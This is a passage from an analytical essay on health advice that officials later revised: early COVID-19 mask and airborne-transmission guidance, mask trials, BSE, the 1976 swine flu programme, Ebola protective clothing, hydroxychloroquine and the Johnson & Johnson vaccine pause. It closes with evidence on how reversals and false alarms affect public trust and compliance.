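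The supply argument did not apply to cloth masks, which people could make from old T-shirts. CDC recognised this in April, when it recommended cloth masks to the public and reserved medical masks for hospitals. WHO needed a different justification for rejecting cloth masks in March, but its guidance gave none.

Two agencies had already distinguished supply limits from effectiveness in their advice to hospitals. *Variation of National and International Guidelines on Respiratory Protection* found that in January 2020 all the initial guidelines recommended respirators for staff in direct contact with patients. As supplies ran low, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, and later CDC, accepted medical masks where no respirators were available. WHO instead made medical masks its standard recommendation and kept respirators for procedures that produce aerosols. The European and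 American wording made it clear that hospitals should return to respirators once they had them again.

### From a cautious brief to a categorical tweet

WHO's specialists were more careful than its tweet, which conveyed hardly any of their doubt. Their *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), published a day after the tweet to update a brief of 27 March, said that airborne spread "may be possible" during certain medical procedures. They advised interpreting early findings of the virus in air samples with care, promised updates, and noted that the American and European agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients.

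The brief and the March mask guidance were both set to expire two years after publication. WHO replaced the mask guidance after 18 days, so its expiry date never took effect. The tweet had no expiry date. Old statements also keep circulating. In May 2020, Facebook pages shared Fauci's March interview without its date, as though he still opposed masks.

WHO's tweet was addressed to the public, and most people would have understood "not airborne" to mean that they could not catch the virus from the air in a room. The best defence of the tweet is that infection specialists used "airborne" more narrowly than everyone else, for diseases such as measles that can infect people across a building and require special isolation rooms in hospitals. Using the word for COVID-19 might have caused panic and sent more people after scarce respirators.

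WHO's experts also observed that most infections happened at close range and took this as support for droplet spread. Greenhalgh and colleagues reply that aerosols, too, are most concentrated near the person who exhales them. Close-range infection is therefore expected under either theory and isn't evidence for one over the other.

Japan's government gave advice without settling the dispute, and its early documents made no firm statement about how the virus spread. On 9 March 2020, its expert panel warned people about places that combined poor ventilation, crowding and conversation at close range, which was sensible advice whether droplets or aerosols were responsible.

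### Who was on the panel

WHO's position on transmission came largely from a group of infection-control experts. Most were hospital clinicians who, in Greenhalgh and colleagues' account, were reluctant to consider evidence beyond randomised trials. That reluctance is a serious problem when the question is how particles move through air, which physicists and engineers can measure but nobody is likely to study in a trial. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* adds that during 2020 the group engaged only to a limited extent with such mechanistic evidence.

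WHO chose its original advisers because it needed people who knew what a hospital could actually do, and it needed them within days. It brought in other expertise fairly soon, adding an engineer's perspective to the mask panel in June 2020 and experts on ventilation and aerobiology in August. Maria Van Kerkhove, its technical lead on COVID-19, publicly welcomed the engineers' contribution in July. Yet WHO did not accept that aerosols were important until April 2021, and Greenhalgh and colleagues found that a review of airborne spread it commissioned that year was written without any aerosol scientists. Inviting outsiders probably has little effect if the original group still decides what counts as evidence.

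A dispute in Quebec shows how differently the two professions could interpret the same evidence. In June 2020 the province barred health staff from using N95 respirators except for a few procedures. The nurses' union challenged the rule at a labour tribunal and won in March 2021, when the judge criticised the public health institute's expert for "false arguments". More than 100 health professionals, many of them infection specialists, then objected in a public letter. They wanted estimates of how many infections respirators would prevent and how many workers would suffer skin injuries, headaches and fatigue. The request was fair, but they did not ask for similar estimates for the existing rule, under which the harm from too little protection would have been infection.

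### What the trials found

Researchers later published three large randomised trials of masks against COVID-19.

| Trial | Comparison | Main result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Advice to wear surgical masks against no such advice | Odds of infection 18 per cent lower | 46 per cent lower to 23 per cent higher |
| Bangladesh | Villages with mask promotion against villages without | Symptomatic infections about 9 per cent lower | 18 per cent lower to no difference |
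| Hospitals in four countries | Medical masks against N95 respirators | Infection rate 14 per cent higher with medical masks | 23 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher |

In the spring of 2020, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues in Denmark gave surgical masks to half of about 6,000 people and advised them to wear the masks outside the home for a month. Among those who completed the trial, 42 of 2,392 people in the mask group became infected (1.8 per cent), compared with 53 of 2,470 in the other group (2.1 per cent). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it was too small to reveal a modest benefit. It also could not test whether masks protect other people, which was the CDC's main reason for recommending them.

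Jason Abaluck and colleagues addressed that question by randomising 600 villages in Bangladesh, with about 340,000 adults. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent. Symptomatic infections were about 11 per cent lower in villages that received surgical masks than in control villages. The reduction was smaller in villages that received cloth masks and could have been due to chance. Maria Chikina and colleagues later pointed out that staff knew which villages were receiving masks and had enrolled about 9 per cent more people there. The raw numbers of symptomatic infections in the mask and control groups were almost equal, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on whether staff counted both populations in the same way.

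The hospital trial, by Mark Loeb and colleagues, compared the two kinds of mask among about 1,000 health workers. It ruled out a doubling of risk with medical masks, the limit the researchers had set, but not a 50 per cent increase, which might matter a great deal to a hospital manager. Many of the workers may also have caught the virus outside work, which would make any difference between the masks harder to detect.

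In January 2023 Jefferson and colleagues updated their Cochrane review, which pooled trials on flu and COVID-19. They concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to flu-like or COVID-like illness. The relative risk was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.09. Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence that masks made any difference, and a *New York Times* columnist concluded that mask mandates had done nothing. In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She explained that the review had examined efforts to promote masks and that the results were inconclusive.

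The disagreement is partly about which question matters. Someone deciding whether to wear a mask on a crowded train wants to know how well it works when worn properly. The review is of little help with that, because many people in the trials wore their masks only some of the time. Jefferson's side can answer that a government can only recommend or require masks, so trials of promoting them measure the relevant effect. That is a good argument about policy, but the review's confidence interval includes a 16 per cent reduction, and reading it as proof of no effect repeats the error of March 2020.

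A small reduction could also matter in an epidemic. If each infected person infects 1.1 others, 1,000 infections lead to about 2,600 in the tenth round of spread (1,000 × 1.1^10). If masks prevented a tenth of these infections, each person would infect 0.99 others and the tenth round would have about 900 infections. No trial has shown that masks achieve this in a whole population, but few trials are large enough to rule it out.

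### Was the first advice unreasonable?

In early March 2020, it was reasonable to ask the public to leave medical masks to hospitals, and it would have been even if officials had been sure that masks helped everyone. The fault was mainly in the wording. Fauci could have told viewers: "We don't know whether masks protect healthy people in the street. Hospitals are running short, so please leave medical masks to them. We'll look at this again in two weeks." PolitiFact reported that when Fauci was asked in 2022 whether he would take back what he had said, he replied that he "would have analyzed it a little bit better".

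WHO's rejection of cloth masks is harder to excuse. They cost almost nothing and didn't reduce hospitals' supplies, so even a modest chance of benefit could have justified a conditional recommendation. The Bangladesh results don't settle whether cloth masks work, so WHO may have been right about their effect, but it was still wrong to rule them out "under any circumstances" on the evidence it had. By April, when CDC had changed its advice because people without symptoms were spreading the virus, WHO also had less reason to wait until June to change its own.

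WHO was wrong to deny airborne spread, in substance as well as wording. It could defend droplets as the leading theory in March 2020, but it had no grounds for calling airborne spread misinformation, particularly when two major health agencies were already recommending airborne precautions in hospitals. Opening a window took little effort whichever theory was right, and WHO could have recommended it to everyone while scientists argued.

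## Other health advice that was revised, and the kinds of error it shows

CDC asked vaccinated Americans to wear masks again in July 2021 in response to a new variant, whereas WHO had denied airborne spread without good grounds. Only WHO made a mistake it could have avoided at the time, but critics cite both as examples of experts changing their minds. Issuers change their advice for four reasons, which people often confuse.

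| Reason for the change | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The issuer did not believe the advice | Its private documents from the same date contradict what it told the public |
| The advice was wrong on the evidence of its day | An independent reviewer with only that evidence would have advised something else, or the same thing less firmly |
| The advice was reasonable but overtaken | It passes that review, and the new advice would have been better on the original date too |
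| The situation changed | It passes that review, and the new advice would have been wrong or needless on the original date |

The outcome does not show whether the original advice was reasonable. A forecast that gives a pandemic a 10 per cent chance may be right even if none comes. The assessment also depends on the claim and the date, because a single announcement can mix good and bad claims, and a claim that was fair in one year may be indefensible four years later.

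The test is hard to apply. Private documents are usually available only to an inquiry, and reviewers who know the outcome find it difficult to ignore. Objections recorded at the time are a useful check, although people object to almost every decision.

### British beef, 1986 to 1996

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in December 1986. For the next ten years, according to the official *BSE Inquiry*, the government told people there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, any risk was most unlikely, and beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new brain disease in ten patients. That disease, now called variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain.

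The early assurances had some basis. People had eaten sheep with a similar disease, scrapie, for about two centuries without apparent harm. In February 1989 an expert group led by Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. That November the government banned the most infectious cattle organs from human food.

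The comparison with scrapie became less convincing in May 1990, when Bristol University scientists found that cats could catch a similar disease. On 13 May Robert Lacey, a microbiologist who had once advised the government, said people should stop eating beef until half the herds had been destroyed. Two days later the agriculture ministry, led by John Gummer, issued a press release headed "British Beef is Safe: Gummer", The Independent recounted.

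By September 1994 scientists had become significantly more worried about the risk to people, but the government did not tell the public. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* describes the inquiry's finding that at least some of those making public statements knew people might have caught BSE before the 1989 ban. They kept reassuring the public to offset alarmist press coverage, a practice one witness called "leaning into the wind".

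Lord Phillips, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in October 2000. According to The Independent, he cleared the government of lying and found no concealment after the first six months, but criticised it for not giving a balanced picture of the risk. Ministers had often called beef safe without explaining that its safety depended on removing the dangerous organs. In 1995 inspectors found that removal was sometimes incomplete, with pieces of spinal cord still attached to some carcasses.

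The evidence therefore contradicted the assurance by 1994 at the latest, and an unqualified "safe" was already hard to defend in 1990. The assurance was also close to advice that its issuer did not believe, though Phillips thought ministers were sincere. It was not worded as provisional. Better advice in the 1990s might have saved only some of the victims, because many had probably eaten infected meat before the 1989 ban.

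### Swine flu, 1976

The American government made the opposite mistake with swine flu. Early in 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus resembling the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Twelve others fell ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits caught it. By March, investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of Joseph Califano, a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next. On 10 March CDC's outside advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not discuss these figures. CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Five days after the meeting, David Mathews, then health secretary, told the budget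 director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". It is unclear whether Mathews believed this or was trying to impress the budget director, who controlled the funding.

Some advisers may have used their figure for both the chance that the virus would spread and the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If so, the implied chance of another 1918 was between 1 in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02) and 1 in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). If a million people could have died, even the lower chance implies 400 expected deaths, so preparing a vaccine was reasonable.

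President Ford announced a plan in March to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccination started on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection, but the pandemic never came. On 16 December the government suspended the programme because its monitoring had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death per two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 deaths in all.

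Sencer's main error was to combine the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Manufacturers needed an order within about two weeks to secure enough eggs for growing the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked at what point the government should stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer. CDC staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Sceptical state officials later claimed they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a second outbreak, but even that might have been too slow.

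In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg nevertheless favour ordering the vaccine at once and injecting it only after a trigger everyone can understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They accept that some people, somewhere in the world, would have to die first. Sencer pointed out that officials had reconsidered the programme three times in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that in March Ford had stated no conditions beyond uncertainty about a pandemic, so he had no basis for changing course when advisers told him a pandemic was still possible.

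By the four-way test, the warning was reasonable, but the commitment to vaccinate everyone was too firm for the evidence. The programme also includes a clear example of a changed situation. In late January 1977 a different strain, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine against it was combined with the swine flu vaccine, so Califano released the combined version for people at high risk. He could do so without implying that the December suspension had been a mistake.

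### Protective clothing for Ebola, 2014

CDC's advice on Ebola failed much sooner after its first real trial. On 1 August 2014 it recommended that hospital staff treating a patient wear a gown, gloves, eye protection and a face mask. For certain procedures or heavy contact with body fluids, it advised adding items such as double gloves, leg covers and a respirator. No American hospital had yet treated the disease. Hageman, Hazim and colleagues (2016), in *Infection Prevention and Control for Ebola in Health Care Settings*, explain that in such cases CDC relies on the best information available, including expert opinion and its guidance for similar diseases. CDC had also told the public that any "advanced hospital" could care for Ebola patients safely.

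On 28 September an ambulance took Thomas Eric Duncan, who had recently arrived from Liberia, to a hospital in Dallas. He died of Ebola on 8 October. Doctors diagnosed it in two of his nurses on 12 and 15 October, and both survived. On 20 October CDC issued new advice that staff should cover all their skin, train repeatedly and have an observer watch them put on and remove protective equipment. CDC's director, Tom Frieden, admitted that the earlier guidelines "didn't work for that hospital", according to Newsday's *CDC tightens rules on caring for Ebola patients*.

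The agency was less frank in its fact sheet, *Tightened Guidance for U.S. Healthcare Workers on Personal Protective Equipment for Ebola* (2014). It said the change was meant to avoid "ambiguity" and described the new equipment as the August list plus coveralls and hoods, minus goggles. But staff now needed double gloves and a respirator for all care of Ebola patients, which in August had been extras for particular tasks.

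Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, had an independent panel review the response. The *Report of the Independent Panel* (2016) concluded that CDC had tacitly admitted the first guidelines were inadequate and had lost credibility as a result. The panel also found that officials' edits during government clearance sometimes made messages more reassuring than the situation warranted.

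A separate panel convened by the hospital's owner found that the nurses had followed CDC's procedures but still had exposed skin, according to Relias Media's *Expert report* (2015). After CDC staff arrived, the equipment and training changed from shift to shift, and hospital staff lost confidence that they were up to date. The panel could not establish how either nurse caught the virus, so better clothing might not have protected them.

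The August clothing advice was probably reasonable when CDC issued it, but it was harder to defend by late September. CDC staff had attended a course in Belgium in August run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity with long experience of Ebola, and CDC acknowledges in its fact sheet that the charity's guidance protects skin from all exposure to body fluids. The "advanced hospital" claim had weaker support from the start, since having an intensive care unit does not show that a hospital's staff can remove contaminated clothing safely.

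### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for emergency use against COVID-19. The FDA can grant such an authorisation if it is reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. President Trump had already suggested that hydroxychloroquine could be a "game changer", and on 21 March he called for its immediate use. Many people could therefore have mistaken an authorisation based on a low legal standard for an official endorsement of the drugs.

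When the FDA (2020) revoked the authorisation 79 days later, it described the evidence it had in March: laboratory studies, a brief Chinese report on 100 patients that did not specify the comparison group, and a non-randomised French study of 20 treated patients. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely, which made it harder for patients with lupus or arthritis to get them. The FDA limited the authorisation to hospitalised adults and heavier adolescents who could not take part in a trial.

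New trials were the main reason for the reversal. In the final results of RECOVERY, a large British trial, 27 per cent of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent of those given usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA acted on preliminary figures. Its scientists also re-examined the laboratory studies it had relied on in March. They calculated that the authorised doses would leave too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, and that a high enough dose would be too toxic. The FDA could have made this calculation in March, so the authorisation was partly wrong on the evidence available then, as well as partly overtaken by the later trials.

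Clyburn (2021), who chaired Congress's Democratic-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, wrote that a senior FDA official had warned the agency's commissioner about the weak science and the health risks soon after the authorisation. The subcommittee reported in August 2022 that White House officials had put inappropriate pressure on the FDA. Its strongest evidence concerns their attempts to restore the authorisation after June, including a petition that a White House adviser drafted, a Michigan hospital group submitted and the FDA rejected. This evidence does not establish that political pressure caused the decision in March.

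### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended that doctors stop giving the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine while the agencies investigated a rare kind of blood clot. Six women aged 18 to 48 who received it had developed clots in the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was about 0.9 cases per million. The agencies called this a "pause" "out of an abundance of caution", and the FDA's acting head expected it to last days.

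The agencies had good reasons to act on six cases. European doctors had reported similar clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors also needed an urgent warning that heparin, a common treatment for clots, might make this kind worse.

CDC's outside advisers reviewed the evidence in a public meeting on 23 April, the closest thing to an inquiry. By then the agencies knew of 15 cases of the clots, three of them fatal, among nearly 8 million doses. The rate had roughly doubled to 1.9 per million, probably in part because doctors now knew what to look for. Among women in their thirties it was about 12 per million. The advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume use. The agencies ended the pause that day and added a warning about the clots.

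The pause was reasonable on the evidence available, and it ended when the agencies had the information they were waiting for. The danger was real. In December 2021 CDC advised people to choose other vaccines where possible, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted this one further. Pausing was much less risky in the United States, which had plenty of other vaccines, than it would have been in a country with no alternative.

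### Which errors were cheap to undo

Describing these cases requires two terms besides false alarm and false reassurance. A *premature endorsement* is support for a measure before there is adequate evidence that it works. A *precautionary pause* is a temporary halt while the issuer investigates a possible harm. A pause is not necessarily an error, but it can prove needless or last too long.

| Case | Type | Verdict on the original advice | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
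|---|---|---|---|---|
| British beef | False reassurance | Wrong on the evidence by 1994 at the latest | The wording | Infections from eating beef |
| Swine flu | False alarm | Reasonable warning, premature commitment to vaccinate everyone | Plans for vaccine still in storage | More than 40 million injections |
| Ebola clothing | False reassurance | Clothing advice overtaken, claim about hospitals poorly supported | The written advice | Two infections, whatever their exact cause |
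| Hydroxychloroquine | Premature endorsement | Partly wrong, partly overtaken | The legal authorisation | Doses already taken, belief in the drug |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Precautionary pause | Reasonable | The pause | Any infections among people who missed a dose |

Every issuer could change its advice within days once it decided to, but the lasting harm came from what people had already done or failed to do. For that reason, it would have helped to separate ordering the swine flu vaccine from injecting people with it. Injections could not be reversed, whereas the government could have written off unused vaccine, which Sencer had expected to cost about $100 million.

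Revising written advice could also cause problems. CDC revised its Ebola advice eight days after the first nurse's diagnosis, but the stricter equipment list contributed to national shortages of some items. Hospitals had already been stockpiling because nobody had told them how much they needed.

The time an error takes to show is just as important. Ebola symptoms appear within three weeks of infection, so hospitals soon learned that something had gone wrong. Variant CJD takes years to develop, and for most of that time ministers could correctly point out that nobody had fallen ill. A body that gives reassurance about a slow hazard should therefore state how long harm would take to appear.

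### The advice nobody remembers

These five cases do not show how often early advice fails, because governments set up inquiries after disasters and scandals, and journalists rarely report that last year's guidance is still sound. Suppose issuers reverse 10 of every 100 pieces of interim advice, and people remember 80 per cent of the reversals but 5 per cent of the rest. They will remember 8 reversals and 4 or 5 pieces of advice that held, so reversals will seem to make up almost two-thirds of the total instead of a tenth.

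In March 1983, before scientists had established the cause of AIDS, US health agencies asked people in high-risk groups to stop giving blood "as a temporary measure". The agencies were right that blood could carry the disease, but one part of the precaution grew into a lifetime ban on donations by men who had had sex with men since 1977. The FDA kept that ban until 2015, long after blood banks had good tests for HIV.

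Nobody appears to have counted how much interim health advice later proved correct. Norris and colleagues assessed how WHO wrote its emergency guidelines, and NICE's figures cover how long its COVID-19 recommendations lasted, but neither source measures how many recommendations proved correct. Norris and colleagues' figures do show that the word "interim" in a title was a poor guide to whether WHO had planned a review. Of the 15 guidelines on H1N1 flu, 2 had "interim" in the title and 8 gave a date for expiry or updating. Of the 52 on Ebola, 19 had the word in the title but only 4 gave a date.

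The closest substitute comes from settled guidelines. In 2014 Mark Neuman and colleagues traced 619 strong recommendations by American heart associations into the next edition of each guideline. The associations kept 80 per cent, downgraded or reversed 9 per cent and left out the other 11 per cent. They kept about 90 per cent of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, but only 74 per cent of those based on expert opinion, case studies or customary practice.

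Interim advice usually has weaker support than these guidelines, so it may well survive less often, but the study can't show by how much. A fair count would have to list every interim recommendation at publication, before anyone knows how it turns out, and later record whether it was confirmed, changed or never tested.

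## What reversals and false alarms cost in trust

Even an issuer whose interim advice usually holds will have to reverse some of it. Many officials fear that each reversal reduces public trust, and conclude that they should stay silent until they are sure. Whether they are right depends on how much trust an issuer loses with a reversal, and whether people who trust it less also stop following its advice.

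### Trust, trustworthiness and compliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on somebody whose work they cannot fully check, knowing it may turn out badly. An issuer is *trustworthy* to the extent that it is honest and good at its job. *Compliance* is doing what the advice recommends, for whatever reason.

Suppose the NCSC advises firms to log what their AI agents do, and the security manager of a haulage company reads the advice. If a newspaper she respects calls the agency incompetent, she may trust the agency less even though it is as good as before. If the agency loses half its testing staff and nobody outside hears about it, it becomes less trustworthy, but she trusts it as much as before. If her insurer makes logging a condition of cover, she will turn it on even if she thinks the agency is useless.

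The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than the common aim of more trust. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. In a Gresham College lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that nobody can obtain trust directly, because the other party decides whether to give it.

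On O'Neill's view, an issuer that was wrong should help readers judge how far to rely on it next time, rather than try to restore its poll ratings. It should publish its original reasons, what it got wrong and how much of its earlier advice held up. One objection is that most readers lack the time or skill to make that judgment, and in an epidemic a mistaken loss of trust can lead to deaths. The standard is easier to apply to security staff, who assess suppliers for a living, than to a frightened public.

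Some loss of trust after a reversal is reasonable. Suppose the manager thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the agency is good and reverses 10 per cent of its interim advice, and a 20 per cent chance that it is poor and reverses 30 per cent. After one reversal, the chance that it is good falls to 57 per cent (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.06)). Five pieces of advice that held would bring it back above 80 per cent, but only if she noticed that they had held. A reversal made only because the situation changed should not count against the agency.

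### The argument for waiting until sure

The case for silence has four premises:

1. A reversal lowers people's trust in the issuer.
2. The loss is large and lasts.
3. People who trust an issuer less follow less of its later advice.
4. Waiting for firmer evidence would avoid the loss.

Experiments support the claim that reversals lower trust, although the effect is fairly small. In a COVID-19 study, *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) reminded some people that officials had first advised against masks and now recommended them, and others that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did. Both accounts were true by late 2020. The passages also covered other topics, such as spread by children.

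In the larger of the two experiments, with 1,399 Americans, people who read about changes rated the trustworthiness of health authorities at 4.80 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.17 among people who read about consistency. That is a d of about 0.24, compared with about 0.28 for the authorities' expertise and 0.15 for people's intention to get vaccinated. Gretton and colleagues had no neutral group, so part of each gap may be a benefit of stressing consistency. Participants also already knew about most of the changes, so the experiment measured the effect of being reminded of them rather than of first hearing about them.

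The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020. Reversals in COVID-19 projections were associated with lower trust in science (Dolan, 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*). But alarming accounts of the projections increased support for using models to guide policy by 21 per cent, mainly among people who knew less about science (*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*, 2020). An issuer can therefore gain support at first by exaggerating its certainty, then lose trust when the projection changes. Kreps recommended acknowledging the uncertainty in models from the start.

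The link between trust and compliance is much weaker than surveys suggest. Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, found the usual pattern in Germany, where people who trusted scientists more were also much more willing to get vaccinated (a correlation of 0.58 to 0.67). They then ran three experiments with 3,761 people to test whether trust was the cause. Participants read ten real statements by COVID-19 scientists and learned which had proved correct. One group saw a set in which eight were correct, and the other saw a set in which two were.

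The poor record lowered trust considerably (d between 0.47 and 0.87), but it did not make people less willing to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. In one experiment, people who saw the poor record were slightly more willing to get vaccinated.

This is good evidence that experts can be embarrassed without people ignoring all their advice. But the statements were about matters such as symptoms and waves of infection, and none was about whether a protective measure worked. Someone who learns that scientists misjudged the timing of a wave can still believe in vaccines, whereas a reversal on masks bears directly on whether to wear one. Gretton and colleagues did find some effects on intentions. In their smaller experiment, Canadians who read about changed advice were less willing to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.16),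 though Americans were not. The researchers in both studies measured people's intentions within minutes of reading, so neither study could detect a slow loss of trust over several years of changing advice.

### Who lost trust in the health agencies

Trust in American health agencies fell much further during the pandemic than in these experiments. In a January 2022 Pew Research Center survey, Tyson and Funk asked 10,237 adults how changes in official advice had made them feel (*Increasing Public Criticism, Confusion Over COVID-19 Response in U.S.*, 2022).

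| Reaction to changed advice | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 60% | 69% | 53% |
| Wondered whether officials were holding back information | 57% | 77% | 41% |
| Less confident in the recommendations | 56% | 76% | 40% |
| It made sense, because science is always being updated | 56% | 36% | 74% |
| Reassured that officials were keeping up | 43% | 20% | 62% |

(Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.) Fifty-six per cent of adults said the changes made sense and 56 per cent said they had lost confidence, so at least 12 per cent must have said both. People who understand why advice changes may therefore still lose trust in it.

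Republicans and Democrats lived through the same reversals, but Republicans' opinion of health officials fell much further. Between March 2020 and January 2022, the share who thought officials were doing a good or excellent job fell from 84 to 26 per cent among Republicans and from 74 to 69 per cent among Democrats.

Hamilton and Safford (2021), in *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline of Trust in Science Agencies*, tracked part of this split in three New Hampshire surveys, each of between 650 and 1,155 people. In March 2020, 74 per cent of Republicans trusted agencies such as CDC for information about the virus, but by July only 25 per cent did. Trust among Democrats and independents rose slightly. Hamilton and Safford attribute the Republican decline to President Trump, who praised CDC in February and was attacking it by July, and to the conservative media that repeated his attacks.

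The dates support them. CDC reversed its mask advice on 3 April, between the March survey and the one that began on 16 April. Republican trust had fallen only modestly by then, and most of the collapse came later. But three surveys in one state cannot rule out other causes, such as anger at lockdowns, and the reversal may have made CDC an easier target. If it did, the same change of advice would have reduced trust much less in a calmer country.

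Kreps and Kriner's experiments are weak evidence against this explanation, because a short experiment is a poor way to measure the effect of prolonged criticism. Criticism of COVID-19 models from Republican politicians had little effect on participants, but by May 2020 most Republicans had already heard such criticism from their own side for weeks, so one more example could hardly change their minds. A quotation from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, reduced support for using the models by 13 per cent, apparently because people did not expect it from a Democrat.

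Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025), in *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, found that confidence in CDC fell by 26 per cent between February 2020 and June 2022 and had not recovered by October 2024. Confidence in local health departments rose by 19 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Local departments had passed on much of the same changing advice, which is another sign that reversals were not the whole problem.

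More recent declines have little to do with the reversals of 2020. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that the share of adults who trusted CDC for reliable vaccine information fell from 63 per cent in September 2023 to 47 per cent in January 2026. Democrats accounted for most of that fall, which came during Trump's second presidency. In November 2025 CDC withdrew its statement that vaccines do not cause autism, without new evidence to justify the change. Messages that stress uncertainty about vaccines reduced both trust in CDC and willingness to get vaccinated, according to The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines*. Chan's *Enhancing Trust in Science* (2025) describes a wider decline in Americans' trust in science since early 2025.

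O'Neill would treat all these polls with caution. She thinks such polls may reflect what people tell pollsters more than any active refusal of trust, according to Times Higher Education's *Onora O'Neill*. Wingen and colleagues' results give her view some support, since their participants reported less trust but did not plan to behave differently.

### After the vaccine pauses

Confidence in two Covid vaccines fell sharply in spring 2021, when governments paused their use and millions of people heard about a possible harm at once. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe dropped from 52 to 37 per cent within days of the pause in April. Several European governments had suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March, and the share of people who thought it unsafe rose from 43 to 61 per cent in France and from 40 to 55 per cent in Germany.

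The damage seems to have been mostly limited to those two vaccines. KFF found in late April that 64 per cent of American adults had received a COVID-19 vaccine or wanted one as soon as possible, compared with 61 per cent in March. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca on 11 March, and Kim Sønderskov and colleagues reported in the *Danish Medical Journal* that Danes' willingness to get vaccinated held up.

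Vaccination figures are harder to interpret. Daily doses in the United States peaked at about 3.4 million in the week of the Johnson & Johnson pause and then declined. Critics blamed the pause, but that vaccine made up less than 5 per cent of doses, and many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose by mid-April. Nobody can know how many doses would have been given without the pause. The polls also don't show how much trust the agencies would have lost if they had kept the vaccine in use and a newspaper had then revealed the clots.

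### False alarms and missed warnings

Research on weather warnings has tested the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to warnings after several have proved false. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. They found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, after allowing for other differences between the storms and places.

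That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not how people responded to the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their data did not capture. In four surveys, JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) questioned 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. People's estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Self-reports may be inaccurate, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory remains uncertain.

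LeClerc and Joslyn controlled the number of false alarms in the experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. People followed the advice less when it had produced more false alarms, and made worse decisions as a result. The effect among the 354 participants was significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions.

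A calculation suggests why stating a probability helps. If salting costs £1,000 and untreated ice costs £6,000, the town should salt whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. On nights with a 20 per cent chance, salting is the right advice, even though it will prove unnecessary four times out of five. Drivers who hear only "ice tonight" will count those four nights as errors, but they have no reason to do so if the town tells them there is "a one in five chance, so we are salting".

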